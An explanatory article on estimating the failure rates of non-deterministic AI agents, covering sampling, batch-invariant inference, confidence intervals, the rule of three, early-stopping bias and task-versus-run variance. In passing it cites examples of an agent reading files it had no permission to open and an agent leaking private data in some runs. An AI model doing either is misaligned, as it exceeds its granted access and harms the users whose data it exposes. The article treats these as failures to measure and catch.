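# Measuring the reliability of non-deterministic AI systems with repeated trials

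## Why the same AI system gives different results, and what a failure rate means

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it call tools, such as a search engine or a command line, read the results, and act again until the job ends. Ordinary software nearly always returns the same output for the same input, but an agent can finish a job on one attempt and fail it on the next. Its reliability is therefore a probability, which people estimate by repeating the attempt many times and counting the successes.

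*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by the same AI agent to make the same change to Django, a Python framework for building websites. The agent, built on the freely downloadable model Qwen3-32B, had to add a method to the class that splits long lists into pages. Both attempts ran at temperature 0, a setting that in theory removes chance from the model's output. The two outputs matched exactly for 93 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). At the 94th, the first continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code". The first attempt then searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

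A prospective user of this agent can learn very little from two attempts. The user would want to know how often it fails, how many attempts it takes to find that out, and, once the agent is in use, which results are unusual enough to suggest that something has changed.

A *task* is a fixed input or assignment, such as the Django change, that the system can attempt repeatedly. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task; papers also call it a trial, a sample or a rollout. The *failure rate* is the probability that a run fails, under a stated definition of failure and stated operating conditions. Observing one failure in two runs does not establish the failure rate, because that result is compatible with rates of both 10% and 90%.

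### Sampling

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A piece of software called the decoder then picks one token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy customer-service agent with four possible next tokens. Looking up the order has a probability of 63.7%, escalating the case 20.2%, asking a clarifying question 14.2% and denying the request 1.9%. A decoder that draws at random from these probabilities will deny the request about once in fifty runs, even though the customer and the model are the same each time.

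Temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are. The figures above are for a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probability of the lookup rises to 86.9% and that of the denial falls to 0.1%. At 2, they are 45.3% and 7.9%. Each token the decoder picks becomes part of the input for the next step. A few different tokens may only change the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent they can produce a different tool call, which returns a different result, and the two runs then diverge further.

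The random draws come from an algorithm that determines its whole sequence from a starting number, called the seed. The same seed applied to the same probabilities therefore gives the same tokens, but the probabilities can shift slightly from run to run.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

At temperature 0, the decoder always picks the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. Outputs still differ because computers round the result of every addition to a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

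*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces the changing order to the way servers group requests. To use the hardware efficiently, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic (*kernels*) divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The article also shows that a common explanation, that graphics chips carry out many operations at once and finish them in an unpredictable sequence, is mostly wrong for text generation. Its author, Horace He, repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip and got bit-for-bit identical answers.

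Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, use a row of four numbers to illustrate how batch size, the number of rows processed together, can change a result. If the row arrives alone, two processing units each add one pair and then combine the results. If it arrives with three other rows, there are enough rows to keep the units busy, so a single unit adds all four numbers in sequence. Rounding can make the two sums differ. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. The resulting difference in a token's score is usually tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can reverse their order, and the text differs from that point on.

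He measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both wordings state the same fact, so a scorer would pass either one. Small divergences in a chatbot's answers will often be harmless in this way, but the Django runs show that an agent's are not always harmless. Fixing the seed does not help with this part of the problem either. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's service still diverged occasionally, at a small number of token positions.

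*Batch-invariant* inference fixes this by using kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 of He's Feynman answers were identical. The same kernels with a fixed seed also make sampling above temperature 0 repeatable.

Deterministic inference is slower. In He's test, a job of 1,000 short completions took 26 seconds normally, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after some optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an overhead of about 34% for SGLang, a program for serving models. The slowdown can be larger under load. In *LLM-42* (2026), the throughput of a server handling ten ordinary requests fell by 56% when one request that needed determinism was added, and Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. Their own system keeps the fast kernels and pads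 every batch to a constant size while the model is generating. This raised throughput by 15 to 324% over the batch-invariant approach, so the slowdown may well shrink. For now, the *Batch Invariance* documentation for vLLM, another serving program, lists the feature as beta, and operators have to switch it on.

The guarantee they get is narrow. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes in hardware, kernel version, number format or the number of chips that share the model. Getting the same output every time also does not make that output correct. If the Django agent had run on a batch-invariant server with everything else fixed, it would have followed the same path every time and either passed or failed every trial. Repeating the trials would not have shown how close it was to the other outcome.

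### Tools, environments and scoring

Much of the variation in a deployed agent's results comes from sources other than the model's arithmetic, and Hydari and Iqbal list several. The program around the model builds the model's input for each run from retrieved documents, stored memory and current policies, so two runs that look the same to the user may start from different text. A database row can change between runs, a web page can disappear, or a request can time out, causing the program to retry or give up. A provider may also replace the model without changing its name.

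Even the computer an agent runs on can affect its results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared machines with ample and limited resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and found a gap of 6 percentage points in their scores. The companies at the top of such leaderboards are often separated by less than that. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later adjusted the time limits, processors and memory for version 4.0, which reduced timeouts and errors.

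A scorer then decides whether the run succeeded. Some scorers check for an approximate match with a reference answer, and others use a second language model as a judge, which adds a second source of chance. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, used a model as a judge and also marked any query that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong. This is defensible, since a real user would not wait forever, but it means that a slowdown at the provider raises the measured failure rate.

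Repeating a measurement can reveal inconsistent scoring, but not a scorer that makes the same error every time. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, compares this kind of error to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so that its readings agree with one another but are all wrong. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including faulty checks and instructions. Repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points but left their ranking almost unchanged. Running the unrepaired tasks more times would not have corrected the scores.

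### What a failure rate has to state

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adopts a rule from older branches of engineering that a claim about reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions under which the claim holds (the *operating envelope*) and documented evidence. Calculating a failure rate also requires a record of *exposure*, the amount of use during which the failures occurred.

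Whether a run counts as a failure can depend on more than its final answer. Pan and colleagues would count it as a failure if an agent returned the right answer after reading files it had no permission to open, and as a success if an agent noticed that it lacked the information it needed and handed the case to a person. A scorer that checks only final answers would score both cases the opposite way.

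The envelope covers the intended users, the kinds of input, the tools and the conditions the designers expect. It should also include the machine's memory and processing power, based on Anthropic's evidence. A failure rate holds only while these stay materially the same. If the operator changes the prompt, the model or a tool, the old rate no longer applies, and someone has to retest whatever the change affects.

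Pan and colleagues show why exposure matters, using reports from companies that tested self-driving cars on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The event they study is a disengagement, in which the car leaves autonomous mode.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

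Waymo has the most events and the lowest rate, because it drove much further than the others. Zoox has about a quarter as many events and roughly seven times the rate. (A disengagement is not a crash, and a car that behaves dangerously without anyone taking over adds nothing to the count, so the definition of failure limits these numbers too.)

For an agent, the exposure unit might be the run, the hour spent on tasks or the tool call, and the choice can determine which of two systems looks better. Suppose two agents each fail 10 runs out of 100. The first takes half an hour and 40 tool calls per run, and the second takes an hour and 10 tool calls. Their failure rates per run are equal. The second agent is better per task-hour, with one failure in ten hours against one in five, but worse per tool call, with one failure in 100 calls against one in 400. Someone who hands over separate jobs will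 care about the rate per run. The operator of an agent that works around the clock may prefer the rate per task-hour, and the rate per tool call is useful where any single action, such as deleting a record, can do damage.

Stories about failures usually leave out the total number of attempts. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal found that Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The case shows that this kind of error happens, but calculating its rate would require the number of similar conversations. For this reason, Pan and colleagues use incident narratives only to classify causes.

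### Repetition, rewording and consistency

Running a system repeatedly on an identical input measures a different property from varying the input between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call steadiness under identical conditions *consistency* and steadiness under changing conditions *robustness*. They test robustness by rewording instructions ("end my plan" for "cancel my subscription"), injecting tool faults or reordering the fields in a database's reply. An agent on a fully deterministic system is perfectly consistent by construction but may still fail when a customer phrases the request differently. A tester who changes the wording on every run and reports the spread in results as randomness confuses the two properties, and cannot tell whether to work on the prompt or the sampling.

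An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Suppose one agent always solves the same seven tasks out of ten and always fails the other three, while another has a 70% chance on every task. Both average 70%, but the first agent's user can learn which tasks not to give it, while the second agent's user has to check every result. Mustahsan and colleagues make the same point with two hypothetical agents at 73% accuracy, one consistent from run to run and the other erratic.

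Real agents fall in between. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one coding agent ten times on each of 500 software repairs. The average success rate of a single run, called pass@1, was 34.4%. The chance that five runs on the same task would all succeed, called pass^5, averaged 15.5%. If every task had carried the same 34.4% chance of success, pass^5 would have been only about 0.5%. So the agent solved some tasks dependably, but a good part of its average came from tasks that it solved only sometimes. An agent can also be consistent by failing every run, so consistency alone does not make it good.

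### Normal and abnormal results

If some failures are normal, one failed run doesn't prove that something has gone wrong with the system. To judge that, an operator needs a *baseline*, a recorded distribution of results to compare later ones against. An *anomaly* is a run, or a shift across many runs, that is improbable given the baseline. For an agent that normally fails one run in ten, a single failure is unremarkable, but eight failures in twenty runs would be an anomaly. A successful run that made 400 tool calls would also be an anomaly if 40 is usual.

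An anomaly may be harmless; the 400 calls may mean only that a customer asked for something unusually large. Harmful behavior can also be statistically normal, which is easier to overlook. If the agent was already leaking private data in 2% of runs when the operator recorded the baseline, a comparison with the baseline will not flag further leaks at that rate.

Alerting can therefore go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is an alert when nothing relevant has changed or gone wrong. A *missed anomaly*, or false negative, is a real fault or change that triggers no alert. If a system normally fails one run in ten, an operator who reacts to every failed run will get many false alarms. An operator who waits for eight failures in twenty runs will get very few, but may not notice for some time that the failure rate has doubled.

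## How many runs one failure rate needs: the probability theory

The operator in the last example knew that the agent normally fails one run in ten. In practice, such a figure is an estimate from a limited number of runs, and a second batch would give a different one. Probability theory describes how much these estimates tend to differ from the true rate, which lets a tester work out how many runs are needed. That number depends heavily on the failure rate and the precision required. A rough estimate of a 10% failure rate takes 139 runs, while a precise estimate of a 0.1% rate takes about 100,000.

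### The standard error

Consider one task under fixed conditions. Each run fails with the same probability p, and the outcome of one run gives no information about the next. The runs are then *independent draws*, like tosses of a biased coin. The number of failures X in n runs follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to place x failures among n runs. The natural estimate of p is the observed share of failures, X/n.

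To see how much this share varies, score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. The average score is p. The squared distance from that average is (1 − p)² with probability p, and p² with probability 1 − p, which averages out to p(1 − p). This is the variance of a single run. The variances of independent draws add up, so X has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing X by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

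SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a failure rate of 10% and 100 runs, the standard error is 3 percentage points. Halving it to 1.5 points takes 400 runs, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs.

Real runs may not be independent. A provider outage may cause every run that started in the same minute to fail, and an agent that keeps notes between runs may repeat an old mistake. A batch of such runs gives less information than the same number of independent runs. Pooling different tasks causes the same problem on a larger scale. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), intervals that allowed for shared prompts and games were a median of 4.1 times as wide as those that treated all trials as independent.

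The formula also covers a benchmark of n questions, each tried once, if the questions are a random sample from a larger pool. Then p is the failure rate over the whole pool. An evaluator who cares only about those n questions is estimating a different failure rate, and NIST, the US standards agency, has shown that the two rates need different estimates of uncertainty.

### Where the normal approximation fails

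According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws has approximately a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center. This gives the textbook 95% confidence interval, also known as the Wald interval:

X/n ± 1.96 × √((X/n)(1 − X/n)/n)

A *confidence interval* is a range, calculated from a batch of runs, that estimates the true failure rate. If many testers each ran their own batch and computed a 95% interval, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true failure rate. The share that contain it is the procedure's *coverage*. For 10 failures in 100 runs, the 95% Wald interval is 4.1% to 15.9%.

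With few runs, or a rate near 0 or 1, the binomial distribution is lopsided and the normal approximation becomes inaccurate. One failure in 20 runs gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a failure rate can't be negative. No failures in 20 runs gives an interval of zero width at 0%, but 20 successes don't prove that the agent never fails. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns of this collapse in tests of agents that operate a computer, where testers may run each configuration only a few times.

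The Wald interval collapses to zero width whenever a batch of runs contains no failures, which is common. An agent with a true failure rate of 10% has a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure (0.9²⁰), and the interval then misses the true rate. Across all possible outcomes, the nominal 95% interval covers the true rate only 88% of the time. Coverage can be even lower with 100 runs if the failure rate is also lower. At a rate of 1%, 37% of 100-run batches contain no failures, and coverage is 63%.

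### Three other intervals

The Wald interval computes its standard error from the estimated rate, which is why an estimate of zero produces an error of zero. The *Wilson interval* instead tests every candidate value of p using that candidate's own standard error. It keeps the values for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives:

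center = (X + z²/2)/(n + z²)

half-width = z/(n + z²) × √(X(n − X)/n + z²/4)

Since z² is about 4, the center of the Wilson interval is roughly the failure rate after adding two imaginary failures and two imaginary successes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives an example with 30 observations and an estimated success rate of 88%. The Wald interval runs from 76.3% to 99.6%, and the Wilson interval from 71.9% to 95.5%.

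The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which X or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which X or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but this guarantee usually makes the interval wider than necessary.

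A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate is before any runs. A common prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. With this prior, the updated distribution after X failures in n runs is Beta(1 + X, 1 + n − X), and its middle 95% is a 95% *credible interval*. Given the prior and the observed runs, the true rate has a 95% probability of being in this interval. A confidence interval does not support that statement, though people often read it that way.

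The methods give these 95% intervals for a batch of 20 runs with one failure, and for the same batch had that run succeeded:

| Method | 1 failure in 20 | 0 failures in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation (Wald) | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.1% to 24.9% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.2% to 23.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

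The last three methods give nearly the same upper limit, which matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on the agent. After one failure in 20 runs, the agent's true failure rate could be almost one in four.

The Wilson interval's coverage is only approximately 95%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* describes it as close to the stated level with as few as three runs. That holds on average over all possible rates, but not at every rate. If an agent fails 6% of the time and the tester makes three runs, even one failure produces an interval that starts at 6.15%, just above the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only when all three runs succeed, which happens 83% of the time. A tester who needs guaranteed coverage of at least 95% has good reason to use Clopper-Pearson, although its intervals are wider.

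### The dispute over the central limit theorem

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended that AI evaluators compute standard errors from the central limit theorem and form confidence intervals that extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Miller, who works at Anthropic, wanted this to replace reporting scores with no measure of uncertainty. The paper applies the theorem to evaluations with "a large number of questions", and its examples use made-up results on real benchmarks of 164 to 9,622 questions.

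Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that many benchmarks are now much smaller, because expert-written questions and long agent tasks are expensive. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, has 75 tasks, and the AIME mathematics competition has 15 problems. Bowyer and colleagues tested the competing intervals on simulated data with known success rates. They drew 100 rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this experiment of 80,000 data sets with five random seeds, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

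At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the central limit theorem contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Coverage is worse on smaller benchmarks, and averaging the binomial formula over all rates in the same way gives about 77% at 10 questions. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated levels at every size, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was too wide. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the central limit theorem intervals failed on real results from a 20-question test of tool use by the software company LangChain, where some extended outside the possible range and others had zero width.

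The main simulation favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true rates concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, and with fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. With the concentrated rates, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small samples, but their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the normal intervals. The case against the normal interval therefore doesn't depend on the favorable setup. If anything, the normal interval's average coverage of 92.5% understates the problem for reliable systems, since its coverage is only 63% at a failure rate of 1%.

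The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Miller's recommendation assumes many questions. For samples of intermediate size, the choice makes little difference. With 137 correct answers out of 164, the normal interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%. The choice matters when there are only a few dozen runs or the rate is near 0 or 1, and repeated runs of a single task often have both features. The Wilson interval is no harder to compute and no worse on large samples, so there is little reason to use the normal interval for pass/fail results.

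*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reached the same conclusion from separate simulations on synthetic data and subsets of real benchmark results. The paper recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass/fail rate with 15 to 100 items, and its software reports no statistics for fewer than 15. It also favors reporting intervals over the bare standard errors that Miller suggested, because readers of a standard error tend to assume a normal distribution. For comparing two systems on the same questions, however, it found that another method had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian one.

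Sources also disagree about the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the observed results with replacement and takes the interval from the spread of the resamples' averages. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) recommends running each input several times and then resampling the inputs, which keeps each input's runs together. Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, and Anglin found the basic version to be among the least accurate methods. When failures are rare, the bootstrap can be inaccurate because the original batch may contain none. No resample can then contain one either, so the interval contains only zero, as the Wald interval does in the same case.

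### Four versions of "how many runs?"

A tester who asks how many runs are enough could mean any of the following:

| Question | Runs needed | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many runs give an estimate within a margin m? | 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m² | ±5 points at 90% success | 139 |
| How many runs will probably reveal a failure that occurs at rate p? | ln 0.05/ln(1 − p) | a 1% failure, with 95% probability | 299 |
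| How many runs without a failure show that the rate is below u? | about 3/u | an upper limit of 1% | 300 |
| How many runs give a standard error that is a fraction r of the rate? | (1 − p)/(p × r²) | 10% of a failure rate of 0.1% | 99,900 |

**Estimating within a margin.** The first formula sets 1.96 standard errors equal to the margin and solves for n. It requires a guess at p, the quantity the tester wants to measure. The tester can get a guess from a small pilot or assume 50%, the value with the largest variance. For a margin of 5 points, assuming 50% instead of 90% raises the number of runs from 139 to 385. Smaller margins take many more runs. At 90% success, a margin of 2.5 points takes 554 runs and a margin of 1 point takes 3,458. The formula relies on the normal approximation, which introduces little error with 139 runs and about 14 failures. The Wilson interval for that result also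 extends about 5 points on each side of its center.

**Seeing a failure at least once.** The same 139 runs are less useful for discovering rare problems. The chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, 139 runs give a 75% chance of seeing it and 299 runs give 95%. For a failure that occurs in 0.1% of runs, a 95% chance takes 2,995 runs. Seeing the failure once shows that it can happen and may give an engineer an example to study, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens.

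**Bounding the rate after no failures.** Suppose that a tester has finished n runs and none failed. The true rate might be zero, but it might also be small and the tester lucky. A one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which a failure-free batch would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n, a result called the *rule of three*. After 300 runs without a failure, the rule gives an upper limit of 1%, and the exact figure is 0.99%.

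This is the same equation that produced 299 runs above. The tester uses it before a test to find how many runs are likely to reveal a failure of a given frequency, and after a clean test to set an upper limit on how frequent failures could be. A clean test does not show that the rate is 1% or that the system is safe, because a system that never fails and one that fails once in 1,000 runs would both usually pass.

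The limit also depends on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) tested chatbots 30 times per condition on a single scenario and reports Wilson intervals of 0 to 11.4% for behaviors that never appeared. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 10% for the same data because it applies the whole 5% error allowance to that limit, whereas a two-sided interval splits the allowance between both ends. The paper also states that its intervals don't support conclusions about other scenarios, and more runs of the same scenario would not change that.

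**Estimating a small rate accurately.** A margin of 5 percentage points is too wide for a system that fails once in 1,000 runs. To tell whether the rate is nearer to 0.1% or 0.2%, a tester needs an error that is small compared with the rate. Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative standard error, √((1 − p)/(np)). For this to equal 10% when p = 0.001, the tester needs n = 99,900 runs.

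The tester should expect about 100 failures among those runs, and the number of failures determines the precision. When failures are rare, a relative standard error of 10% requires roughly 100 of them. Collecting that many takes 9,900 runs at a failure rate of 1% and about 100 million at a rate of one in a million, which is why researchers have looked for sampling methods that produce rare failures more often than ordinary use does.

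### Why stopping on a good result biases it

All these calculations assume the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. In practice, people look at results as they arrive and are tempted to stop when the numbers look good.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of runs. A developer makes ten runs and stops if at least nine succeed. Otherwise, the developer makes ten more and reports the success rate over all 20. The average reported rate under this plan is 82.4%, even though every run is genuine and counted. The average is too high because the developer reports a lucky start as the final result but follows an unlucky start with more runs, which tend to bring the rate back toward 80%.

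Early stopping also weakens upper limits. Suppose a tester plans to use 300 clean runs to show that the failure rate is below 1%, but one run fails. A test planned for 473 runs from the start would support the same limit with one failure, so the tester makes 173 more runs and sees no more failures. The result looks the same as that of a planned 473-run test, but this tester had two chances to pass. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing at 300 runs and a further 2.6% chance of passing at 473. The total is 7.5%, not the 5% that the tester would report.

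The chance of error keeps growing each time a tester checks the results. If a tester recomputes a normal 95% interval after every run and never stops testing, the interval is certain to exclude the true rate at some point. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain that a fixed-size interval's guarantee holds only if the number of runs is chosen beforehand. *CELEUS* (2026) raises the same objection to several methods that aim to make evaluations more efficient by choosing examples adaptively.

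### Tests that permit early stopping

A *sequential test* is designed for checking results repeatedly as runs come in. The classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possible rates. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent fails 10% or 20% of the time. The tester starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each run. A failure is twice as likely under the 20% rate, so it multiplies the score by 2. A success is slightly less likely under that rate (80% against 90%), so it multiplies the score by 8/9. The tester stops and concludes that the rate is 20% if the score reaches 20, or that it is 10% if the score falls to 1/20.

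If the true rate is 10%, the score's average multiplier per run is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the score *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks. The same argument in reverse limits the chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is 10%. The test can end quickly, since five failures in a row are enough to conclude that the rate is 20%, and 26 successes in a row are enough to conclude that it is 10%. If the true rate is somewhere in between, the test can take much longer, and neither conclusion will be exactly right.

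A *confidence sequence* extends this idea from two rates to all of them. It is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true rate. Hsu and Shekhar build theirs by running a separate betting game against each candidate rate. The interval contains the candidates against which the bets have not yet multiplied the starting money by 20. The tester can stop at any time, for any reason, and the current interval is still valid, but it is wider than an interval designed for that exact number of runs.

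Hsu and Shekhar also tried to shrink the intervals faster by using older models' results to choose the most informative next question. Picking questions at random sometimes worked better than their more elaborate rules, so a tester can get the main benefit of early stopping without a prediction model.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces optstop, a Bayesian tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when a credible interval becomes narrow enough, or when further runs have almost stopped narrowing it. In a Bayesian analysis, the updated distribution depends on the prior and the observed runs, but not on the reason for stopping. Pilditch's method requires the questions to be in random order, so that a block of easy ones at the start can't end the test too soon.

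Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten runs per question. In each setting, the software completed all of the roughly 2,000 runs and recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped 57% to 97% of the runs, or 59% to 84% in settings with pass/fail scores. The shortened tests' scores differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 points at most. The experiment compares each shortened test only with its own full version, so it does not measure how often the intervals would contain the true rate over many repeated evaluations, the frequency that a confidence sequence guarantees.

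Stopping on precision is much safer than stopping on a good score, but the score still affects when a test stops. Intervals for pass/fail results are narrower near 0% and 100%, so a run of early successes can end a test sooner than a mixed start. Pilditch added a safeguard for success rates below 1%, where the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether it is narrow enough to stop. This helps evaluators look for a dangerous ability that a model shows only rarely. The tool has no matching safeguard near 100%, so someone measuring a highly reliable agent would need to score failures as 1 and successes as 0 to get the same protection.

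## More tasks or more repetitions, and how to compare two systems

An evaluator who can run an agent 5,000 times could give it 5,000 tasks once each or 500 tasks ten times each. The average success rate should be about the same either way. The first design estimates that average more precisely, but only the second shows how dependable the agent is on any one task.

### Two sources of variance

Suppose a benchmark has n tasks and the agent attempts each one T times. (In the previous section, n was the number of runs.) The agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ. Across the population of tasks that the benchmark represents, these probabilities have mean μ and variance τ², the *between-task variance*. The outcome of a single run on task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of this variance over all tasks is the *within-task variance*, σ².

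Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of the benchmark score in two steps. With the tasks held fixed, the average of T runs at task i has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/T. The score averages n such figures, so the runs contribute σ²/(nT). Now imagine unlimited runs, which would reveal every pᵢ exactly. The score would still depend on which n tasks the benchmark happened to contain, and this contributes τ²/n. The two contributions add up:

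Var(score) = τ²/n + σ²/(nT)

For pass/fail results, τ² and σ² sum to μ(1 − μ), so anyone who knows the average score μ and one variance can find the other variance by subtraction.

Take 500 tasks, an average success rate of 34% and a mean pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) of 0.10. These figures are close to those of the coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times on each of 500 repairs. The total is 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.224, which leaves 0.124 for the variance between tasks. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

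| Runs per task | From the runs | From the choice of tasks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Someone who cares only about these 500 tasks needs only the column for the runs, and can reduce that error by repeating the tasks as many times as the budget allows. If the score is meant to represent software repair in general, 1.6 points of uncertainty remain however many times the tasks are repeated.

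*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true/false questions and never change their answers. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would always give the same two-point gap, but a new set of 100 questions would typically move either score by about five points. Wang therefore objects to confidence intervals on Terminal-Bench that reflect only the spread between runs. The objection is right if readers take the score as a measure of general command-line skill, though such intervals do describe performance on the benchmark's own tasks.

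The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample from the population, but benchmark developers rarely choose them randomly. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The figure of 1.6 points is therefore probably too low.

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. Miller considers true/false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-task variance is 1/12 and the within-task variance is 1/6. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so its chance of being right on each question becomes 0 or 1. The within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples to 1/4. The total variance is unchanged, but repeating trials can no longer reduce any of it.

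### Dividing a fixed budget

If every run costs the same, a budget of B = nT runs fixes the second term of the formula at σ²/B. Only τ²/n depends on how the evaluator divides the runs among tasks, and it is smallest with as many tasks as possible and one run of each. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. That ratio is higher than any they measured, but with the variances in the 500-task example the reduction is still 66%. Running 400 tasks once each would reduce the error further.

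*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) arrived at the same priority for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the score. The paper's planning method therefore added new questions first, and tried different prompt wordings only after it had used all 200 available questions.

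New tasks are not free, however, because someone has to write and check them. If preparing a task costs c times as much as one run, the standard error for a given budget is lowest at

T = √(c × σ²/τ²)

With the variances above and c = 20, the best number is about four runs per task.

All of this concerns the average success rate across tasks. A user who wants to hand over one particular job needs the success rate on that job, and other tasks provide little information about it. If each task is run only once, a pass could mean that the agent has mastered the task or that it got lucky, as the textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab explains. Even ten runs are a small sample, since nine successes in ten give a 95% Wilson interval of 60% to 98%.

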